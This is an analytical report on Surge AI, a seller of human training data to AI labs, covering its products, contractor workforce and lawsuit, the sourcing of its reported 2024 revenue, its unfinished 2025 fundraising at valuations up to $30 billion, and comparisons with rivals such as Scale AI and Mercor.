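# Surge AI's reported revenue and its 2025 fundraising valuation

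## What does Surge AI sell, and how does it make money?

Surge AI is an American company that sells human data, meaning examples, ratings, corrections and test tasks that people make and developers use to train or evaluate AI models. Its main customers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few people outside the industry had heard of Surge before mid-2025, when The Information, a technology news outlet, named it the largest data-labelling firm, ahead of the better-known Scale AI. Press reports that summer put its 2024 revenue above $1 billion and described talks about a first outside investment. Interpreting these reports requires knowing what Surge sells and how much of each customer's payment it keeps.

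Edwin Chen founded the company in 2020, after about a decade of work on content moderation and recommendation algorithms at Twitter, Google and Facebook, according to a 2026 profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. The idea came from those jobs. According to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, Chen's team at Facebook needed 50,000 correctly labelled businesses for a prototype rival to the review site Yelp. An outside vendor took six months and marked restaurants as coffee shops and coffee shops as hospitals. Chen started Surge with "a couple million" dollars of savings, by Contrary Research's account, and has since bootstrapped it, meaning that he has run it on its own income without outside investors. OpenAI became a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and Chen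 says that Surge has been profitable almost from the first day.

### What a frontier lab buys

A language model trained only on a large body of text can write fluently, but it hasn't yet learned which answers people want. Labs usually teach it this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A contractor, whom Surge pays by the task or hour and does not count as an employee, reads two answers to the same question, picks the better one and explains the choice. The lab typically trains a second model to predict such choices, then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Surge AI wrote in a March 2023 case study that Anthropic bought ratings of this kind after trying several other labelling platforms and finding the quality too low. Surge's contractors also did red teaming for Anthropic, which meant trying to get past the model's safety defences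 so that the lab could fix the weaknesses.

Ratings only compare answers a model already produces. To teach the model something it does badly, a lab buys answers written by experts and trains the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). In an advert on the Connecticut Bar Association's job board, the Surge subsidiary DataAnnotation seeks finance professionals both to rank model outputs and to write answers to finance questions as training examples.

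A rubric is a scorecard that an expert writes for one task. In 2025 Surge and Meta built AdvancedIF, a test of how well models follow instructions, in which people wrote every prompt and rubric. One prompt sets up a fitness assistant that must put safety first, sound encouraging, use no more than two emojis and avoid exclamation points. The user mentions a torn knee ligament, then asks for a plan to look muscular at a wedding in two months. A simple script can't check whether the plan takes account of the knee, but a second AI model can if it is given a rubric. Surge AI (2025) reports that Meta trained such a grader on thousands of expert evaluations, then used its judgments as the reward in further training. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model gained 6.7 percentage points on the test. Meta, the buyer, gives the same figure in its own paper, by He, Li and Zhang. This is decent evidence that training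 with expert rubrics works, though it does not compare Surge's rubrics with a cheaper seller's.

Since about 2025, the labs' demand has moved towards reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks where AI agents practise and are scored automatically. Surge had an internal group building them by September 2025, and Contrary Research describes them as the product Surge marketed most heavily by August 2026. The company's blog shifted at about the same time. It lists its first study of such an environment in November 2025, and many of its 2026 posts are about agents doing office work or models that Surge trained on its own data.

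Labs do not publish the environments they order, but Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of public benchmarks, gives a fair idea of what they contain. In the tax edition, tax experts base each task on a real piece of professional work. They write the client's request, assemble the records, and define the expected result and grading criteria. Each task then goes through three layers of expert review. The 50 tasks contain 1,789 files. In one task, an industrial silo-services company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log buried in the files shows crews working in five states. An agent passes a task if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. The best model on the October 2026 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

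Surge also sells ready-made datasets. In *Frontier Data for Enterprise*, it offers the same services to ordinary companies that want to test or train models on their own workflows. The US Army and Air Force have also been customers. As far as outsiders can tell, most of Surge's revenue still comes from a handful of labs.

### One order, from request to finished item

Surge's best-documented order is an early one from OpenAI, which wanted school-level mathematics problems to teach its models to reason in steps. Surge supplied 8,500 problems, now known as the GSM8K dataset. Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman, who announced the dataset for OpenAI, thank Surge for collecting the data. The details below come from Surge AI's own account of June 2022.

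OpenAI gave the writers short instructions. Each problem had to take two to eight steps, use only the four basic operations with arithmetic simple enough to do mentally, and have a whole-number answer. Writers could not reuse a setting. In one sample problem, David has $300, spends half on a bike and a third of the remainder on sneakers, and the solver must find how much he has left ($100).

Surge picked contractors with degrees in mathematics, science or engineering. Another qualified worker reviewed each newcomer's first five problems, and only those who passed joined the team. OpenAI sent machine-written problems for inspiration, but these made so little sense that most writers found it quicker to start from scratch. Software then compared every pair of submitted problems for similarity, and Surge removed near-duplicates, such as two shopping problems that differed only in the goods and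 prices.

Two more people then solved each surviving problem. If either answer differed from the writer's, Surge looked at the problem again. This step is meant to catch second readings that even a careful writer can miss. In one draft, Nathan adds an extra blanket when he is cold, each blanket warms him by 3 degrees, and one night he adds half of the 14 in his closet. Seven blankets give 21 degrees, but a solver who assumes that one blanket was already on the bed gets 24.

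At least three people therefore worked on every grade-school problem, not counting the work on problems that Surge discarded. Such labour is the main cost of the business and partly explains the prices.

### The workforce, the checks and the price

Surge recruits through DataAnnotation, whose website does not name its parent company. Applicants choose a track and take the matching test, called the Starter Assessment. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, DataAnnotation asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and lists starting rates of $20 an hour for general work and $40 for coding. On another recruiting page, it offers $50 to $100 or more to people with science and engineering degrees. Contrary Research found that by August 2026 the advertised rates had reached $25 to $50 for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. A contractor's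 monthly earnings also depend on how much work is available, and Surge does not promise any.

Surge continues to test contractors after hiring them. It puts hidden quizzes in their work, has people review samples, and uses software to track each contractor's performance.

Surge charges more than its rivals. Contrary Research puts its prices at between 50% more and ten times as much, while TBPN Digest puts them at two to five times Scale AI's rates. Surge publishes no price list and charges by the project, so neither range can be checked, and the two may differ partly because they cover different kinds of work. The company pitches to the researchers who will use the data because it believes they can recognise quality and will argue for the budget. Its business with Google reportedly began with an unplanned two-hour call with one researcher.

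Surge's favourite example of why quality is worth paying for is Google's *GoEmotions* dataset (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which contains 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. In July 2022 Surge AI drew 1,000 of them at random, asked its own workers whether the original label was reasonably accurate, and counted strong errors in 308. For example, "daaaaaamn girl!" was labelled anger, and a sarcastic cheer for cold McDonald's food was labelled love. Surge blamed Google for using English-speaking raters in India who were unfamiliar with American slang and politics, and for showing them each comment without the thread around it.

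The examples are convincing, but the 30% figure deserves more caution. Surge sells relabelling, and it produced the figure using its own staff as judges on a question where reasonable people differ. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the result by about three points either way, so the doubt is about the judging. Surge did not report how often its workers disagreed, or test a set of its own labels the same way. Outside evidence is limited. A former Scale AI employee said that Surge often beat Scale in customers' audits, according to TBPN Digest. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, saw "big lifts" from Surge's data but still took the work in-house in 2023.

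In the same post, Surge accused Google of treating labelling as something to "throw warm bodies at", but Surge also relies on a very large workforce. Nguyen (2025), in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*, reports that it has more than one million contractors by Chen's count. Nobody has published how many of them are active in a given month, or how many hold the credentials that Surge's marketing emphasizes. If its account is right, Surge stands out for how it selects, pays and checks these contractors, though it still hires them by the hour.

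### Where a lab's $1,000 goes

A lab pays Surge for a project, and Surge pays contractors through DataAnnotation for the hours they work on it. The remainder covers Surge's small permanent staff, its software and its profit. TBPN Digest illustrates this with a hypothetical $1,000 contract on which $800 goes to contractors. Surge has never disclosed the real split, but the example helps define three terms on which the reported figures depend.

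Gross revenue is the total billed to customers, here $1,000. Net revenue is what remains after Surge pays its contractors, here $200. A run rate scales income from a recent short period, usually a month, up to a full year. If Surge sends one such invoice a month from January to November and two in December, its gross revenue for the year is $13,000. Its gross run rate in December is $24,000, and its net run rate is $4,800. All three figures are accurate, and a journalist could call any of them "revenue" in a headline.

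The only public figure on contractor pay comes from a company post on Glassdoor's *DataAnnotation Company Updates*, in which DataAnnotation says it has paid workers more than $150 million. The statement is undated, doesn't specify a period and gives only a minimum, so it can't be used to calculate the share of a year's revenue that goes to contractors.

Surge has to pay contractors for their hours on every ratings order, but it pays experts only once to make a dataset or environment that it can sell to several labs. The recent shift toward these ready-made products could therefore leave Surge with a larger share of each invoice, though whether it has is unknown.

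### The lawsuit over contractors

The low fixed costs of this arrangement depend on the workers' legal status. On 20 May 2025 a Surge worker filed a proposed class action in San Francisco Superior Court, claiming that the company deliberately misclassifies its annotators as independent contractors. Bloomberg Law reported the filing that day in *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the worker, alleges in *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* that Surge demands unpaid time for training and learning new projects, and that workers have little or no say over their assignments, pay or deadlines. The suit also names Chen personally. Surge has called it "without merit".

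According to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independently established trade. The second condition looks hard for Surge to prove, because it sells the human data that these workers produce. No court is known to have ruled on this point in the case, which Contrary Research described as ongoing in August 2026.

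Scale AI disputed similar claims and then settled. A court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund for its California workers, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a summary by the law firm King & Siegel. A single payment of that size would be small relative to Surge's reported income. Reclassifying workers as employees would cost more, because employees in California are entitled to overtime, paid breaks and expenses, and employers also owe payroll taxes. If those obligations added 10% to the $800 of labour on the hypothetical invoice, Surge's share would fall 40%, from $200 to $120, unless it raised its prices.

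Contrary Research thinks that losing the suit could remove most of the advantage Surge gets from using contractors. That seems too strong, because the suit is under one state's law. Clarkson refers to tens of thousands of affected Californians, a small part of a workforce of a million, although the firm also suggests that people outside California may have claims against companies headquartered there.

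## How well supported is the report that Surge took in over $1 billion in 2024?

Every public figure for Surge's 2024 revenue seems to come from Surge, either directly or through one intermediary. Surge is a private company with no public audited accounts. Its claim of over $1 billion is still believable because it roughly fits what is known about customers' contracts and how Surge funds itself. It is harder to tell how much of that revenue Surge keeps.

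### Where the figure comes from

The Information first reported the figure in June 2025. According to a summary on Ben's Bites, a technology news site, Surge had told its staff that it made more than $1 billion in 2024 and had always been profitable. A company has less reason to exaggerate to its employees than to investors, but these employees had a financial stake, since Surge was soon planning to let them sell shares.

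Reuters followed in July with Vinn and Hu's *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, which credits anonymous sources for the details of the planned sale but gives no source for the revenue of "over $1 billion". Surge declined to comment. The reporters may have repeated The Information's number or heard it from people involved in the sale, who would have gotten it from Surge.

According to Nguyen, Forbes raised the figure to $1.2 billion in September 2025. This may not be new information, since Contrary Research describes the $1.2 billion as revenue that Surge reported. Chen's speaker biography for the 2026 RAISE Summit, a technology conference, returns to the earlier figure of "over $1 billion in annual revenue in 2024". When the host of Lenny's Podcast (2025) congratulated Chen on reaching a billion in revenue in under four years, Chen did not correct him and went on to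 talk about company culture.

These reports probably all come from one source. They are good evidence that Surge claims to have taken in over $1 billion in 2024, but much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

The two figures needn't conflict, since $1.2 billion is over $1 billion. They may also measure different things. *Surge AI*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, calls the $1.2 billion an estimate of "annualized revenue", which would make it a run rate. For example, a company whose run rate rose steadily from $800 million in January to $1.2 billion in December would take in about $1 billion over the year. But Sacra doesn't explain the label, and the same page lists $1.2 billion simply as 2024 revenue.

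### Did Surge pass Scale AI?

Most reports compare Surge's figure with Scale AI's $870 million. However, Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* gives Scale "estimated 2024 revenue of $1.5B", which would put it well ahead of Surge.

Scale AI's $1.5 billion figure is almost certainly a run rate. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) cites the same person for about $870 million of revenue during 2024 and an annualized rate of $1.5 billion by the end of that year. Sacra's data page *Scale AI* also labels the $1.5 billion as annual recurring revenue, dated 31 December 2024.

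Another of Sacra's own numbers rules out the larger figure as revenue for the year. A separate profile, also titled *Scale AI*, says that Scale reported a run rate of "nearly $1B" at the end of August 2024. If Scale had not been billing any faster earlier in the year, it took in at most $670 million in those eight months. To finish the year at $1.5 billion, it would have needed another $830 million in four months, which is a run rate of about $2.5 billion. Bloomberg's source put the rate at the end of the year far below that. (The same profile gives Scale's 2024 revenue as $950 million, so Sacra has published two figures for one year.)

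Another $1.5 billion figure, for Scale's new business, adds to the confusion. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from a venture capital firm, quotes Scale's spokesman Joe Osborne as saying that revenue grew 160% in 2024 and that the company secured more than $1.5 billion in new business. New business means signed contracts, which customers may pay for over several years. Osborne's growth rate implies revenue of about $335 million in 2023.

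The $870 million figure is much better supported than the other Scale figure, and better supported than anything known about Surge. The Information found it in documents that Scale had shown to investors. The figure was also embarrassing for Scale, which had told investors to expect more than $1 billion and fell about 15% short.

Surge therefore probably did take in more than Scale during 2024, by at least $130 million if its claim is accurate. This probably holds whether Surge's figure is gross or net revenue. Sacra describes Scale as marking up the cost of labour and keeping at least half of what it bills, which suggests that Scale's revenue includes what it pays contractors. Surge's figure is directly comparable if it is also gross, and understates Surge's lead if it is net. The main weakness is that the ranking depends on Surge's own unverified claim.

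Scale may still have been growing faster at the end of the year. Its run rate of $1.5 billion exceeds the $1.2 billion that Sacra gives for Surge, if Sacra is right that this figure is annualized.

### Do the known contracts add up?

Contrary Research reports that Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024 and that Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. It isn't clear whether Google's contract had reached that level by 2024. The two contracts total about $250 million, or roughly a fifth of $1.2 billion.

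The rest of the reported revenue has to come from a small number of customers. Sacra attributes most of Surge's growth to about 12 frontier labs, and names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as the most important. If there were only 12 customers, the ten without a reported contract size must have paid an average of $95 million each. A small developer such as Mistral, a French lab that Contrary Research lists as a client, is unlikely to have spent that much on one supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would then have had to spend well above the average, perhaps $200 million or $300 million each.

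Those sums are large for 2024, but not absurd given what Meta paid. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion in a single year on reinforcement learning environments alone. The two known contracts make it very likely that Surge's revenue was in the hundreds of millions, but they don't show whether it was $700 million or $1.2 billion.

Estimates of the whole market don't help much either. By one estimate, the world spent $3.8 billion on data collection and labelling in 2024. Surge's reported revenue would be nearly a third of that, and Surge's and Scale's combined would be more than half. Contrary Research concludes that such estimates miss the large private contracts that labs sign. That is probably right, since Scale's well-documented revenue alone would be 23% of the total, which seems too high in a field with many other sellers.

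### How much of it does Surge keep?

The reports don't specify whether the figure is gross or net, but gross seems more likely. The closest comparison is Mercor, a rival that also sells the work of expert contractors and whose finances leaked in 2026. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). If Surge paid out the same share and its $1.2 billion were net, it would have billed customers $3.6 billion, and the contracts with Meta and Google would be a small fraction of its business.

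If the $1.2 billion is gross, Surge would keep $400 million after paying contractors at Mercor's ratio. It would keep $240 million if contractors received 80%, as in TBPN Digest's hypothetical contract, and $600 million or more with a margin like the one Sacra gives for Scale. Surge's higher prices should increase its share, but it also advertises better pay than many of its rivals. Its actual share could lie anywhere in this range, or outside it.

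Surge has to pay salaries and other costs out of that share before it makes any profit. Reuters, like Chen, calls the company profitable, but nobody has published a profit figure. If Surge had 250 staff who cost $400,000 each, a generous assumption, they would cost $100 million in total. That would leave $140 million to $500 million in the three cases above, before software, legal costs and tax.

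The best evidence that Surge is profitable is that it has grown so large without outside investors. Loans or advance payments from customers could cover losses for a while, but they are unlikely to have sustained four years of such rapid growth. Scale AI, by contrast, had raised about $1.6 billion from investors, so it could withstand missing its profit target in 2024, as The Information says it did.

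### Revenue per employee

Much of the admiration for Surge concerns how few people it employs, but the reported counts differ widely. Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon* says that Surge passed $1 billion in revenue with fewer than 100 employees, while the host of the accompanying podcast said 60 to 70. 20VC's *Surge CEO & Co-Founder, Edwin Chen* (2025), the page for another interview, gives 120. The table divides $1 billion by each count.

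| Source | Staff | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|
| Lenny's Podcast | 60 to 70 | $14 million to $17 million |
| TBPN Digest | 110 | $9.1 million |
| 20VC | 120 | $8.3 million |
| Sacra | 130 full-time | $7.7 million |
| Contrary Research | 250, including part-time staff and consultants | $4.0 million |

The headcount figures must differ partly because Surge hired between 2024 and 2025, and partly because sources count staff differently. Contrary Research's 250 is the only figure that explicitly includes part-timers and consultants. Using 250 instead of 110 cuts revenue per employee by more than half without any change in the business.

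The newsletter writer henrythe9th says Chen privately mentioned revenue of "much more than $33M" per employee. With the 110 staff given in the same post, that would be more than $3.6 billion a year. No other source gives a figure close to this, and a private remark passed on by an admirer isn't enough to support it.

Even an exact employee count would be misleading, because contractors produce most of what Surge sells. Sacra puts the number of contractors at about 50,000, while Chen claims a million. They may be counting different things, such as people at work and people who have signed up.

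The ratio leaves out contractors, who by a rough estimate work far more hours than the staff. If Surge paid two-thirds of $1.2 billion to contractors at an average of $30 an hour, it bought about 27 million hours of work. That is about ten hours a week for each contractor, using Sacra's figure of 50,000, or the equivalent of 13,000 people working full time. Including the 250 staff, revenue per full-time-equivalent worker is about $90,000. The pay rate and the contractors' share of revenue are assumptions, but no reasonable values would bring the result close to $9 million.

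The same problem affects the comparison with Scale, which had more than a thousand employees and so brought in less than $900,000 in revenue per employee. Scale also relied on a large number of contractors. The comparison suggests that Surge has fewer employees relative to its revenue, but it does not show that Surge needs less human work per dollar of revenue.

### Which customers have left, and what has happened since 2024?

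Surge has about a dozen customers, and the average one spends $100 million a year, so losing one can undo a year's growth. According to Contrary Research, most of them also have contracts with Surge's rivals and can easily move work to whichever supplier they prefer. Scale lost business this way in 2025, when its largest customer, Google, and OpenAI both moved to leave soon after Meta bought a stake in the company.

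Surge has reportedly lost at least two customers. One of them, Cohere, left in 2023, so the 2024 figure already reflects that loss. Surge's website still has a page about its work for Cohere.

The reported loss of OpenAI matters more. Contrary Research says that OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 after four years, while keeping the rival suppliers Mercor and Invisible. Yet Reuters listed OpenAI among the labs using Surge that July, and Nguyen still did so in mid-September. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI left late in the year, though the reporters may have relied on an old client list. Quartz's ranking of the AI billionaires of 2025 names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral as clients but not OpenAI, which is consistent with a departure but doesn't prove one. Losing OpenAI at any point in 2025 wouldn't affect Surge's 2024 revenue, only its revenue from 2025 on, by an amount that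 nobody has disclosed.

Other changes had the opposite effect. According to Sacra, Prolific, another seller of human data, said the trouble at Scale sent a wave of work to several suppliers, including Surge. Surge also sells to Chinese labs, and Chen has travelled to China to meet their executives. Contrary Research reports that the six largest of those labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, but it doesn't give Surge's share. This business could suffer if Washington restricted exports of training data as it already does with chips.

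It is also unclear whether Surge stayed ahead of Scale. Scale AI (2026) says that 2025 was its biggest year for revenue, despite the customers it lost, but it doesn't give a total. According to Contrary Research, Surge had not published a newer figure than its 2024 one by August 2026, so there is no sound basis for saying whether its revenue has grown or shrunk since.

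## What valuation did Surge seek in 2025, and did it raise the money?

In mid-2025 Surge sought to sell up to $1 billion of shares, which would have been its first outside investment. Between July and September the company's reported valuation rose from over $15 billion to $30 billion. No completed sale was publicly known as of early December 2026.

### Meta buys half of Scale AI

Events at Scale AI, Surge's main rival, strongly influenced the timing of the fundraising. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which implied that the whole company was worth about $29 billion. Investors had valued Scale at $14 billion a year earlier. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new Superintelligence Labs.

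The deal made Surge look good by comparison, since Meta had put a very high price on a company that apparently had less revenue. It also unsettled Scale's customers. A lab's orders for human data show what its models do badly and what it wants to teach them next, and Meta competes with the labs that place these orders. Vinn and Hu reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI were planning to move away because they feared exposing their research priorities to Meta. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its use of Scale, so the deal may only have hastened its exit. Scale said its business remained strong and it protected customers' data.

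However, the price Meta paid for its Scale AI shares is a poor guide to what Surge was worth. Meta also got Scale's chief executive and a close tie to a supplier, which an investor buying a few percent of Surge would not get.

### The reported prices, July to September 2025

On 1 July Reuters reported that Surge had hired advisers to raise as much as $1 billion and was targeting a valuation of over $15 billion. No investor had yet agreed to that valuation. The sources said that the talks were at an early stage and that the final number could be higher.

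Bloomberg put the valuation at $25 billion or more on 30 July, according to *Surge AI in talks to raise $1 billion at $25 billion valuation* (2025), a summary on the financial news site Investing.com. An anonymous source named three potential investors: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the private equity firms Warburg Pincus and TPG. JPMorgan was reportedly the lead adviser. A price under discussion with investors is firmer than an asking price, but it is not binding, and the summary does not mention an offer from any of the three. None of them runs a frontier lab, so selling them a small stake would not have raised the worry that drove customers away from Scale.

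On 17 September, Forbes reported that Surge was in talks to raise $1 billion at a $30 billion valuation, and that the round had not closed. The report appeared in a profile of Chen, which QOSHE reprinted as *The AI Billionaire You've Never Heard Of*. Forbes also estimated Surge's value at $24 billion, which was a journalist's calculation rather than a price anyone had offered.

A completed sale is better evidence than any of these because buyers have paid the stated price. Surge's rival Mercor, for example, raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, which Foody (2026) announced in November 2026 in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Even then, a few private investors set the price. Forbes (2026) cautions that some of the investment vehicles buying into private AI companies may not see those companies' full accounts.

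The table compares Surge's figures using the revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by a year's revenue. The calculation uses Forbes's 2024 revenue figure of $1.2 billion, which probably comes from Surge itself.

| Date in 2025 | Valuation | Type of figure | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Over $15 billion | Asking price | Over 12.5 |
| 30 July | $25 billion or more | Price under discussion | About 21 or more |
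| 17 September | $24 billion | Outside estimate | 20 |
| 17 September | $30 billion | Price under discussion | 25 |

If Surge took in only $1 billion, the valuations are 15 to 30 times revenue. Moreau (2026) says in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* that Surge ended 2025 with $1.4 billion in revenue, which would make $30 billion about 21 times revenue. But Surge is not known to have published that number, and it may be a run rate.

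The reported price doubled in eleven weeks, while the public revenue figure barely changed. Investors may have seen newer accounts that justified paying more, or they may have competed for a stake. The first figure, "over $15 billion", may also have been set low, since it is consistent with a price of $25 billion or $30 billion. Some of the anonymous sources may have been on the selling side, which gains from headlines about a rising price. The reports don't say which side their sources were on.

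### How Forbes arrived at $18 billion for Chen

Forbes says that Chen owns about 75% of Surge, a stake worth $18 billion at the magazine's $24 billion estimate of the company's value. That made him the richest newcomer on its 2025 list of the 400 wealthiest Americans and, at 37, the youngest person on it. The same stake would be worth $11.25 billion at Surge's original asking price and $22.5 billion at the price discussed in September.

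The $24 billion itself is harder to trace. Forbes introduces it with the words "based on those numbers", straight after giving Surge's revenue and saying that it is profitable. Since $24 billion is exactly 20 times $1.2 billion, Forbes probably multiplied the revenue by 20. (It is also exactly four-fifths of $30 billion, so Forbes may instead have taken a discount from the price under discussion.)

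If Forbes did use a multiple, its estimate is only as accurate as the revenue figure. With revenue of $1 billion, the same method would value Surge at $20 billion and Chen's stake at $15 billion. The estimate also wouldn't be independent evidence for Surge's revenue claim.

Chen's place on the list reflects his large stake in Surge more than the company's value. When Forbes ranked him the richest of 45 new AI billionaires in March 2026, it wrote that Surge "isn't necessarily worth that much more than its competitors", and that Chen was richer than their founders because he had avoided venture capital and kept more than 75% of the company.

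### Who would have received the money?

According to Vinn and Hu, Surge planned a mix of primary and secondary share sales, partly so that employees could turn shares into cash. They do not give the proportions. In a primary sale, the company sells new shares and receives the money, while in a secondary sale the money goes to existing shareholders who sell some of their shares.

If investors had spent $1 billion at a $25 billion valuation, half on new shares and half on existing ones, Surge would have received $500 million, raising its value to $25.5 billion. Employees and any other sellers would have received the other $500 million. The investors would have owned 3.9% of the company, and Chen's stake would have fallen from 75% to 73.5% if he sold nothing. At a $15 billion valuation, the same $1 billion would have bought a larger share, 6.5%.

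A secondary sale would give Surge's staff a way to sell their shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Surge had never held a funding round at which staff could do so. By Forbes's figures, people other than Chen owned about a quarter of Surge, worth some $6 billion on paper.

Surge was already profitable, so its reason for wanting $500 million of new money is less obvious. Reuters says only that it wanted to take advantage of growing demand. The money could pay contractors before customers settle their invoices, or fund datasets and reinforcement learning environments that no lab has ordered yet. It could also help Surge survive the loss of a large customer or an expensive defeat in the lawsuit over its contractors.

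Benzinga also cites an investor who told the business magazine Inc. that the right venture capital firm offers more than money, including a network that supports early-stage companies. That is a weak reason for a company as established as Surge to raise venture capital.

Chen had also spent years criticizing this kind of fundraising. He told Forbes he had "always hated the Silicon Valley status game" and called the typical venture-backed start-up a "get-rich-quick scheme". He argued that companies that raise large sums feel obliged to spend them and hire too many people. A round made up mostly of existing shares would largely avoid that problem, because little of the money would reach the company. It would still give Surge outside shareholders, who might press for faster growth or an eventual stock market listing.

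### What investors would have been betting on

Reuters described the planned sale as a test of whether investors wanted to own data-labelling companies. Supporters expected the leading labs to keep needing human data as long as they develop new models. Sceptics pointed to the industry's low margins and its dependence on human labour, which AI might replace.

If Surge's revenue is gross and it keeps $240 million to $600 million after paying contractors, a $25 billion valuation would be roughly 40 to 100 times that amount, before salaries and tax. Investors could justify that price only if they expected Surge to grow several times larger or to keep much more of each invoice.

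Automation threatens some of Surge's work more than the rest. For example, the AI grader that Meta trained for AdvancedIF removes much paid rating work, but Meta still needed experts to build it. Surge can therefore keep growing while AI takes over its older products, as long as labs keep finding harder tasks that require experts. Surge's move from ratings to simulated workplaces suggests that labs kept finding such tasks up to 2026. An investor paying 25 times revenue needs them to keep doing so for many years.

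Benzinga reported that Kevin Zhang, a partner at the investment firm Upfront Ventures, attributed Surge's unusual position to enormous demand and a few clients willing to sign contracts worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Contracts of that size explain how Surge could grow without investors, but they also make losing a single lab costly for a new shareholder.

### No sign of a completed round

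Neither Surge nor any investor had announced a completed round by August 2026, almost a year after Forbes reported the talks at a $30 billion valuation. Simplify, a job-search site, still noted "no closed round" on its Surge page, which covers events up to 27 October 2026. No round appears to have closed since.

Forbes's estimates of Chen's wealth also suggest that investors did not buy in at $30 billion. *Je jim pod čtyřicet a už jsou miliardáři*, a Czech article by Boháč on the youngest people on Forbes's September 2026 list, reports that Forbes still valued Chen's fortune at $18 billion. The figure was the same in September 2025 and March 2026. If investors had bought in at $30 billion, Forbes would probably have raised its estimate to around $22 billion.

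Forbes revises its estimate of a founder's fortune when the company's price changes. In March 2026 it put the fortune of Steven Hao, a co-founder of the AI coding company Cognition, at $1.3 billion. Boháč puts it at $5.8 billion by September, when Cognition was valued at $48 billion. Chen's figure didn't change, which suggests that Forbes had no new price for Surge. It doesn't show that Surge's value stayed the same while other AI companies' prices rose sharply that year.

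None of this rules out an unannounced deal. Surge avoided publicity for most of its history, and employees could have quietly sold some shares to an investor. A $1 billion round involving several well-known firms and a large bank would be much harder to keep secret, especially since details of the talks had leaked at least three times.

Nobody has explained publicly why the talks produced no announced deal. The two sides may have disagreed about the price, or the reported loss of OpenAI as a customer may have deterred buyers. Chen may also have decided that he didn't want outside shareholders, which is an easier choice for a company that can pay its staff from its own income.

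Several publications have nevertheless treated the talks as a finished deal. Sacra lists $1 billion of funding for Surge in 2025, although its text says only that Surge "initiated" a capital raise that July. Quartz says that Surge "has grown to a $24 billion valuation", but that figure is Forbes's estimate. Moreau opens by giving Surge a "$30 billion valuation" and explains only later that the number came from discussions. On the public evidence, Surge has still raised nothing from outside investors.

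## How do Surge's figures compare with those of its rivals?

Surge reportedly had more revenue than any rival in 2024, but it has published no newer figure, and several rivals have since announced very fast growth. Mercor, for example, reached a gross run rate of $3 billion in autumn 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with Surge's $1.2 billion, which probably covers a whole year. The companies' valuations are equally hard to compare because they range in date from 2022 to late 2026.

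Four smaller rivals also publish figures. Handshake began as a job site for college students and started selling human data in 2025. Turing placed software engineers with companies until OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train Codex, a code-writing model. Micro1 screens experts and supplies them to AI labs. Contrary Research profiles these three companies and gives Turing's revenue. Snorkel AI sold data-labelling software until 2025, when it switched to finished datasets, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

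Most of the newest revenue figures come from chief executives. Snorkel's Alex Ratner gave his company's figure in a blog post. Mercor's Brendan Foody gave his in a post on X, which EconoTimes' *Mercor's $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder's Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026) describes. Handshake's Garrett Lord gave his on a podcast, which Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) summarizes. The micro1 figure is an outside estimate from Sacra's *micro1*.

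| Company | Latest revenue figure | Date | Gross or net | Year or run rate | Latest valuation | Paid or discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Not stated, probably gross | Probably year | $30 billion, September 2025 | Discussed |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | End of 2024 | Probably gross | Run rate | $29 billion, June 2025 | Paid, by Meta |
| Mercor | $3 billion | Autumn 2026 | Gross | Run rate | $20 billion, November 2026 | Paid |
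| Handshake | About $1 billion, AI training only | August 2026 | Gross | Run rate | $3.5 billion, January 2022 | Paid |
| Turing | About $300 million | Undated, cited in August 2026 | Not stated | Run rate | $2.2 billion, March 2025 | Paid |
| micro1 | $1 billion | October 2026 | Probably gross | Run rate | $500 million, September 2025 | Paid |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million | September 2026 | Not stated | Run rate | $3.5 billion, September 2026 | Paid |

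Surge's row uses the 2024 figure because the origin of the $1.4 billion that Moreau gives for 2025 is unknown.

### Old prices beside new revenue

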